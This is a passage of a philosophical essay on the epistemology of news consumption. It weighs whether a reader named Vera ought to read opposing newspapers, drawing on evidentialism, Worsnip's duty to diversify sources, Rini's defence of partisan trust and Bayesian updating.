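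These philosophers would judge such a reader differently. For Feldman and Conee, her belief is justified if it fits her evidence, including whatever she knows about her newspapers. She may still have violated a duty to acquire evidence, if there is one. Siegel's argument is about perception, but if it extends to reading, it would count against her belief when an unnoticed wish to be right has given her the impression that she has heard everything relevant. Under Friedman's principle, she ought to read the opposing paper if she wants to know whether the policy works and can't find out otherwise, but the principle doesn't apply to someone who isn't curious. Worsnip thinks everyone ought to consume media from across the political spectrum. He considers this obligation epistemic. It is also indirectly moral, since people vote based on what they believe.

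Worsnip argues partly from human weakness. We are bad at detecting our own biases, so varying our sources is safer than relying on correcting for bias later. Enke's experiment supports him, since many participants ignored what a computer had hidden from them even though they knew the rule it followed. This gives most people a good reason to read more widely, but it doesn't apply to Vera, who always makes the correction. Worsnip's other reason does apply to her, because even a perfect updater usually has a better chance of reaching the truth with more and better evidence. But the opposing paper would add less than one percentage point to her chance of voting correctly, so if her time is short, she has a fair excuse for not reading it.

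Worsnip objects to the seemingly simpler advice that everyone read only unbiased papers. If "unbiased" means accurate, each reader will find that the papers she agrees with are the unbiased ones, as happened when Vera and Walter judged the same ten verdicts. The philosopher Regina Rini has defended such partisan trust as reasonable, because people who share our values tend to get questions of value right by our own standards. Worsnip answers that this isn't enough to make trust reasonable, since a person who dismisses a speaker out of prejudice also follows her own standards. A subjective Bayesian can't use this answer against Vera, because her trust followed from her prior by correct updating. Anyone who uses it has to say that her prior was unreasonable.

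*Echo Chambers, Fake News, and Social Epistemology* argues that what matters is whether a news source is reliable, not whether someone relies on it alone. Vera's calculation is consistent with this, since a newspaper that praised every policy would leave her at 70% however long she read it. To find out how often a newspaper praises failed policies, she would need to learn from another source which policies failed, because reading the newspaper more carefully wouldn't show her.
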